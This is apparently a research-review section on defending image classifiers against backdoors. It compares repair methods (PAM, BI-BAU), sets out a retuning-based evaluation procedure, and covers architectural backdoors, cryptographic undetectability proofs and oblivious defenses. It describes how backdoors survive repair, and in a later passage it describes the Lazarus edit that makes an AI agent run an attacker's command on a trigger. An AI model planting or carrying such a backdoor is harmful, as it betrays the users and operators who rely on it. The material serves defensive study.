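To explain why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each defended model with those of its backdoored original, the kind of interpolation that Wei, Liu and Zha used for D3. With ordinary defences, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until they made up more than 80%. The ordinary defences had left the models closer to weights at which the backdoor works, so brief retraining could restore it.

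Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is meant to push the model further away. With W₀ for the backdoored weights and W for the current ones, each step is

d = W₀ − W

W′ = W + ρ × d/‖d‖

new W = W − learning rate × gradient of the loss at W′

The program steps back from the current weights, W, towards the backdoored model's weights, W₀. It computes the gradient at the point it reaches, W′, and applies it to W. The training images are the clean set plus images with triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructed, all with correct labels. The model may already classify these images correctly at W, so the gradient there is small. At W′ the backdoor is stronger and the model makes more mistakes, so the gradient is larger and training continues to move W away from W₀.

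FT-SAM also computes its gradient at nudged weights, but it nudges them in the direction that most increases the model's loss on its training images. Min and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by combining FT-SAM with the images from BTI-DBF. After retuning, ASR across four attacks was between 92% and 100% with this combination, compared with between 2.69% and 8.31% with PAM.

Mean ASR after PAM and retuning was between 3.73% and 4.97% in the main CIFAR-10 set-ups, 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets, but its tables contradict this. Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by nearly five on Tiny ImageNet.

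On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a defender doesn't know which attack they face. They suggest raising ρ while clean accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 92%. For Blended, ASR after retuning was 33.29% at a ρ of 0.1, 2.69% at 0.5 and 0.30% at 0.9. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 also reduced accuracy before retuning from 94.03% to 91.99%. A cautious defender could therefore choose a large ρ and accept the lower accuracy.

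### A wider test in 2026

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated both of Min and colleagues' tests on ten attacks and added their own defence, BI-BAU. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR after the query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
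| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |

The main finding held up, since most repaired backdoors returned quickly. But PAM did much worse than in the original study. It uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger, and BTI-DBF works poorly when the backdoor shares features with ordinary classification. After PAM and retuning, ASR was 82.50% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and 72.66% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Even for BadNets, ASR returned to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in Min and colleagues' table, so differences in settings probably matter too.

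The effect of fine-tuning with the real trigger didn't always last either. For Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, this fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 2.60%, but retuning on two triggered images raised it back to 70.80%. Either the backdoor had survived training against its own trigger, or reflections are so easy to learn that two examples would teach them to any model. Retuning a clean model on the same images would settle this, but the detailed comparison doesn't include that test.

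BI-BAU searches for a change to each clean image that preserves its content but makes the backdoored model misclassify it, then trains the model to label the altered image correctly. Extra terms protect the weights that matter for clean images and move the weights that the altered images depend on away from their backdoored values. Across four attacks, all these terms together cut the mean attack success rate after retuning from 65.67% to 5.50%.

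BI-BAU's results also depend on settings chosen for each type of attack, and they were weaker on Tiny ImageNet. There, mean ASR after retuning was 31.91%, SIG returned to 96.72%, and accuracy had fallen from 47.82% to 36.29%. (A version that knows the target label did better, at 13.53%.)

Another experiment is relevant to the claim by Zhao and colleagues that removing a Venom backdoor must damage accuracy. The BI-BAU researchers trained two entangled backdoors, whose internal features were close to those of the target class. BI-BAU kept ASR after retuning below 9% for both, but, at least with this defence, such thorough removal lowered accuracy from about 92% to 75%.

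The same study casts doubt on the BEC as a substitute for retuning. The coefficient can be negative, so the researchers rescaled it with an S-shaped function, on which a clean model scores 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88. These are the results for BadNets:

| Defence | BEC, rescaled | BEC, original scale | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.150 | 0.07 | 3.60% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.164 | 0.09 | 88.60% |
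| SAU | 0.173 | 0.11 | 96.90% |
| ANP | 0.617 | 0.62 | 3.60% |

A low BEC doesn't show that a model would resist retuning. The first three defences have nearly the same BEC, but the backdoor returned after two of them. ANP has by far the highest BEC, yet its backdoor stayed inactive. The BECs and the retuning results may come from separate repairs, which could explain some of the mismatch. Zhu, Liang and Wu found a strong correlation in most cases between the BEC and the success of their adjusted triggers, but adjusting a trigger is a different test from retuning the model.

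Researchers have also used retuning to test models that process both images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor seems to use. Its developers applied different defenses to LLaVA-1.5-7B, then retuned it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After fine-pruning or CLP, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR, while after OrthoPurify it rose much more slowly. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never poisoned, so it doesn't show how many examples would install the backdoor from scratch.

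### A procedure with controls and a stopping rule

These studies suggest how an evaluator could test a repair method before relying on it.

1. Train a backdoored model and a never-poisoned twin with the same recipe. Make a third model by exact purification of the backdoored one.
2. Choose the repair's settings using clean images only, then apply the same repair to the backdoored model and the twin.
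3. Measure accuracy for each class, and ASR with the original trigger. If the defended model's ASR is clearly above the repaired twin's, the repair has failed and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
4. Retune the unrepaired twin on increasing numbers of triggered images until it starts to learn the backdoor. Use a number safely below that point for the real test.
5. Retune the defended model, the repaired twin and the exactly purified model on identical data. Retune another copy of the defended model on an unfamiliar trigger.
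6. Search for an adjusted trigger on the defended model and the repaired twin, with the same limits on pixel changes and queries. Count only the difference between them.

The pass mark should be a maximum gap between the defended model and the repaired twin, set before the first run. Ten percentage points is a reasonable limit for retuning. Min and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Measured against their unrepaired clean model, PAM's largest gap was 7 points, and the smallest gap for any other practical defence was 47. The separation was less clear in other settings. PAM's gap for SSBA was about 12 points on Tiny ImageNet, and the Blended backdoor didn't return after ANP on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

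The evaluator also needs to fix the number of runs in advance, planting the backdoor again for each. A run that exceeds the limit ends the test, and the repair fails for that attack. If the evaluator then changes the settings, the count starts again with new backdoors, since otherwise the settings may fit only the old ones. If all n runs pass, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

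The limit is 26% after ten runs and about 10% after thirty. It applies only to attacks like those tested, so an evaluator should include at least one attack that shares features with normal classification, such as Refool or SIG, and one trained to resist the repair.

### What a defender can do without the trigger

Without the trigger, a defender can't calculate the BEC, retune the model on real triggered images or search for an adjusted trigger. They can run the whole procedure on a trusted model with the same architecture. This shows whether the repair and its settings can remove known kinds of backdoor, but not whether they removed the backdoor in the suspect model, because that model's maker may have trained it differently.

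Huang and colleagues often removed an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and unlearning it, but the known one's disappearance doesn't prove that the unknown one is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) gives a counterexample involving a backdoored retriever, the model that selects documents for an AI search agent. In one test, the defender planted a second backdoor that made triggered queries return a particular document, then trained the retriever to unlearn it. On 512 training examples, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted.

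A defender can also retune the model on a trigger that a method such as BTI-DBF has reconstructed. If ASR for that trigger jumps in the defended model but not in a trusted one after the same repair, there is good reason to suspect that the backdoor remains. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the reconstruction may have missed the real trigger, as it seems to have done for several attacks in the 2026 tests.

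Defenders should keep the original model file and, where privacy rules allow, a log of inputs that produced strange outputs. If a real trigger is found later, they can use that trigger to measure the attack success rate, retune a copy of the defended model, and attempt exact purification.

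## Models that reconstruction cannot repair, and the decision to accept or reject

Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation act on a model's weights. A backdoor can also sit in the code that defines the network, where no change to the weights will remove it. Some backdoors in the weights provably cannot be found by any efficient test. A defender may therefore have to accept a model on incomplete evidence, rebuild it or reject it.

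### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's architecture is its list of operations and the connections between them. Developers often copy it from published code, and several slightly different versions of well-known designs such as ResNet circulate. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in such code by adding a connection from the input image directly to a late layer. The operations along this connection have no trainable weights. They output almost nothing for an ordinary picture but a very large value when the trigger is present, which overwhelms the features the network has computed.

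This path has no weights for training to adjust. The weights elsewhere also have little to compensate for, because the path contributes almost nothing on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, the attack worked about as well as BadNets. These figures are for the best of 50 trained models per attack.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
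| Direct editing of the weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The difference appeared when a simulated user trained the model further. After fine-tuning from German to Belgian traffic signs, the edited weights lost their backdoor within one pass over the data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while the architectural backdoor kept working. In the hardest test, the user replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The two weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural backdoor's trigger still made the network label every face as Will Smith, which cut accuracy to the level of guessing.

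The tradeoff is that the attack is untargeted, because the attacker can't know which class the retrained network will default to. The path from input to output must also contain no trainable weights. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used a program to search for backdoored architectures, the networks unlearned almost every backdoor within a few training passes.

A defender can look for that required path. For a standard design, an even simpler remedy is to load the supplied weights into a trusted library's own definition of the architecture. This removes the path but not any backdoor in the weights. Accuracy should hardly change, because the path adds almost nothing on clean images.

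This remedy works only if the defender can read the model's structure. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) added a similar path to a trained ResNet-18 without further training, using a trigger too faint to see. In their scenario, the attacker uploads the altered model in a form that hides its structure. A defender should reject such a file, since ordinary accuracy tests can't make up for the missing information. Repairs are hard to compare here too. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark marks which parts of a network are malicious, so researchers can't measure how completely a repair removes them.

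### What the undetectability proofs establish

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) defines a backdoor as two efficient algorithms. The first trains a binary classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier's output flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish classifiers made this way from honestly trained ones, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. The tester can only query the classifier in the black-box version of this definition, but sees every weight in the white-box version.

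Their first theorem shows that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, which follows from the standard assumption that one-way functions exist. The backdoored classifier contains a signature checker that overrides the normal answer when part of the input is a valid signature. Nobody without the signing key can produce such an input, even after seeing other triggered inputs. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the checker.

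The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but for a much narrower kind of model. Random Fourier Features is a method that trains a network with one hidden layer, draws that layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer. The theorem has two assumptions:

- At least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard for polynomial-time quantum algorithms. The problems are estimating the length of the shortest vector and finding a set of short independent vectors.
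- The output layer leaves every valid input at least an inverse-polynomial distance from the decision boundary.

Under these assumptions, for any data distribution and any constant c, an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor that changes at most d^(1/c) of an input's d coordinates. The attacker runs the training algorithm correctly on the given data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a random network with a more common activation function, under a different hardness assumption. Neither result covers the deep, fully trained image networks used in most reconstruction experiments.

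The third theorem concerns fine-tuning. A network with weights w is persistent for a loss ℓ if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

so that gradient descent never moves it. For every network N of depth d, there is a network N′ that computes the same function, has depth d + 1 and a size proportional to N's, and is persistent for every loss. The construction runs three copies of N side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one vote, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero.

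The practical threat is weaker than the theorem suggests. The proof uses neurons that output only 0 or 1, whereas networks in practice use activations that give useful gradients. A defender who fine-tuned N′ would see that no weight had changed, which is a strong hint that something is wrong. They could then extract one copy and work on that copy instead. The theorem also doesn't cover pruning, noise or any other change to many weights at once. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent, so none of their constructions is proven to have both properties.

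The signature backdoor's own proof implies that it is weak against distillation. Without a valid signature, the backdoored model gives exactly the same answers as the original, so a student distilled from those answers, in an architecture the defender trusts, would learn nothing about the signature checker. The attacks that pass to students, such as BackWeak, do so because they alter the teacher's answers on clean inputs.

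An attacker who can only poison the training data can't keep the trigger rule secret in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and both stayed at chance when it was hard. But someone who has just downloaded a model has no labelled triggered inputs to train on. The model's maker may also have set the weights directly, a case the result doesn't cover.

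### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defending a model without checking whether it has a backdoor to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, we choose a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong when given x and y directly.

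To apply this to a classifier, the defender first specifies a "canonical" distribution of clean models, chosen independently of the suspect one. A secure procedure must turn any sufficiently accurate suspect model into an accurate model that is essentially a draw from that distribution. The attacker's choices then have almost no effect on the result. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on random samples, so the only security assumption is about the true labels.

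One theorem applies to inputs drawn uniformly from strings of +1s and −1s. Any function on such strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the input's entries. Call a function τ-heavy if every non-zero weight in this sum is at least τ in size. Such functions include shallow decision trees. If the true labels and the suspect model are both within O(τ²) of a τ-heavy function in squared error, an efficient procedure outputs a clean model with error O(τ²). It uses the suspect model only to find which parities matter, which is possible for any model this accurate, even a malicious one. It then estimates their weights from trusted data.

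A second theorem covers labels close to a linear function of n variables, with inputs uniform over a bounded convex region. To label a point x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x* and extends the suspect model's answers at those points linearly to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each random point is uniformly distributed over the region, so the attacker can't concentrate errors at the queried points without lowering the model's overall accuracy. To guarantee an answer within δ, the suspect model must be accurate to δ/20n on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to n.

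Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of x* looks similar but is much less safe, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. The 2022 paper's guarantee for such averaging holds only if the defender knows a limit on how far a trigger changes the input.

Photographs meet none of these conditions, because they aren't uniformly distributed over a cube or a convex region and nobody has a short formula for their true labels. The theorems show that even a perfectly hidden backdoor can sometimes be removed, but they don't give the owner of an image classifier a procedure for removing one.

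### Retraining, replacing and comparing

Such an owner has three alternatives to repair, and they protect against different things.

| Option | Main cost | What it rules out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the weights | A clean set and a programme of tests | Tested kinds of backdoor, up to a measured failure rate | Untested kinds, and backdoors in the architecture |
| Retrain from scratch | A full trusted dataset and a full training run | Anything in the supplied weights | Backdoors from the architecture, data, training code or random numbers |
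| Get a trusted copy | A download and a check that the files match | Changes made after the original release | Anything the original publisher planted or inherited |
| Compare with the declared original | The original weights and a little computing | Any change, if the files are identical; conspicuous local edits, if they aren't | Backdoors spread across many weights, or already in the original |

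Computing power is rarely the obstacle to retraining a small image network. All the experiments by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, with 50 training runs for many of the results, took less than seven days on one consumer graphics card. Labelled data usually costs more than the computing. A user who pays someone else to retrain could ask for a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed algorithm, but producing the proof takes much more work than the training. The user must also control the random numbers used in training, or the provider could use the Random Fourier Features attack.

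Weight comparison became more important in November 2026, when Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) described Microsoft's Lazarus attack in *Lazare, veni foras*. They changed fewer than ten neurons in a finished language model, without retraining it, to make an AI agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The agent otherwise behaved normally on the evaluations they ran. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Image models are also vulnerable to direct editing. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by editing its weights.

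Lazarus's edit can be detected because it makes large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly. Even without the original model for comparison, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. That false-positive rate is a problem for a public repository. If, for illustration, one upload in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 106 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

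In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Even that comparison has limits. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that a scanner that catches experimental edits won't necessarily catch an attacker who designs around it. A backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning could also look like any other fine-tuning.

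Microsoft therefore combines comparison with precautions that still help if the comparison fails. Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official, traceable releases, to ask vendors what they changed, and not to treat popularity as evidence of safety. They also advise keeping credentials and sensitive files out of an agent's reach and logging what it does. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft also recommends comparing every version with its declared original before deployment and after each update, running an agent's code in isolation, restricting its network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

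### A worked decision

Suppose an online marketplace wants to screen sellers' photographs for prohibited goods. It has downloaded a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten categories, one of them weapons. The uploader says the model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. The marketplace has 5,000 photographs that its staff took and labelled. Every figure in this example is illustrative unless it comes from a named study or method.

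Sellers choose the pictures they upload, so anyone who knows a trigger can use it. That makes a backdoor serious enough to justify strict limits.

**Checks before repair.** The marketplace loads the weights into a trusted library's definition of ResNet-18. Accuracy stays at 92%, so the marketplace keeps that definition and discards the uploader's code. It then compares the weights with the official release of the model the uploader claims to have started from. The changes are spread over the whole network, and no small group of weights stands out. This makes a crude edit less likely, but the uploader could still have fine-tuned a backdoor into the model.

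**Limits.** The business needs at least 85% accuracy overall and 85% on weapons. The test models' attack success rate (ASR) may be at most 10 points higher than that of a repaired, never-poisoned twin, both after repair and after retuning on a few triggered images. The marketplace writes these limits down before running anything. It keeps 2,500 photographs for repair and 2,500 for measurement, or 250 per category. With 250 photographs, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the marketplace would need more photographs to confirm that a result of 86% on weapons meets the limit.

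The marketplace picks BI-BAU as its repair because it had the lowest attack success rate after retuning among the practical repairs that Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared in 2026. BI-BAU lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points, so a two-point limit on accuracy loss would have ruled it out from the start. Plain fine-tuning would probably preserve more accuracy, but a backdoor trained to resist forgetting can survive it completely.

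**The test attacks.** The marketplace can't measure ASR on the downloaded model, so it trains its own backdoored ResNet-18s on a public set of product photographs. It uses four attacks, with ten runs planned for each:

- BadNets, which any working repair should remove.
- Refool, whose reflections came back in earlier tests even after training against the real trigger.
- BadNets with Sequential Backdoor Learning, which rehearses the defender's fine-tuning.
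- BadNets with Venom, which makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network.

The table shows the worst results. The gaps are percentage points of ASR above the repaired twin.

| Attack | Accuracy after repair | Gap after repair | Gap after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87% | 1 | 3 |
| Refool | 86% | 2 | 8 |
| BadNets with Sequential Backdoor Learning | 86% | 1 | 6 |
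| BadNets with Venom | 86% | 5 | 35 |

The repair fails against Venom on the third run, and the test stops. The marketplace then tries stronger settings on newly planted backdoors. The gap after retuning drops to 7 points, but accuracy drops to 79%, which is too much damage to the model. The original settings had left too much of the backdoor. A combined figure such as the survivability score might not have shown which limit the original and stronger settings each broke.

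Under its own rules, the marketplace can't accept the repaired model. It could have if all forty runs had passed, but ten passes per attack would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% for each. The uploader might also have used a fifth method that wasn't tested.

Next, the marketplace tries rebuilding the model. It downloads the official public model that the uploader claimed to have started from and fine-tunes it on the 2,500 photographs set aside for repair, reaching 81% accuracy. Staff then spend a little over eight hours labeling another 3,000 photographs, at about ten seconds each, and accuracy rises to 88%, with 90% on weapons. The new model contains nothing from the uploader. The marketplace already relied on the library and its own staff, so the official publisher is the only new party it has to trust.

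The marketplace therefore rebuilt the model. This took about a day of labelling and one short training run, while the repair tests took dozens of training runs and ended in failure. The marketplace should have estimated how much work rebuilding would take before it tested repairs. Repair makes more sense when the uploader's training data would be hard to replace, as with rare medical images.

If the marketplace couldn't get enough photographs to reach 85%, it would reject the model and leave the screening to staff. Even the rebuilt classifier has limited permissions. It can hold a listing for review, but a person must approve any listing in the categories where sellers often try to disguise weapons.
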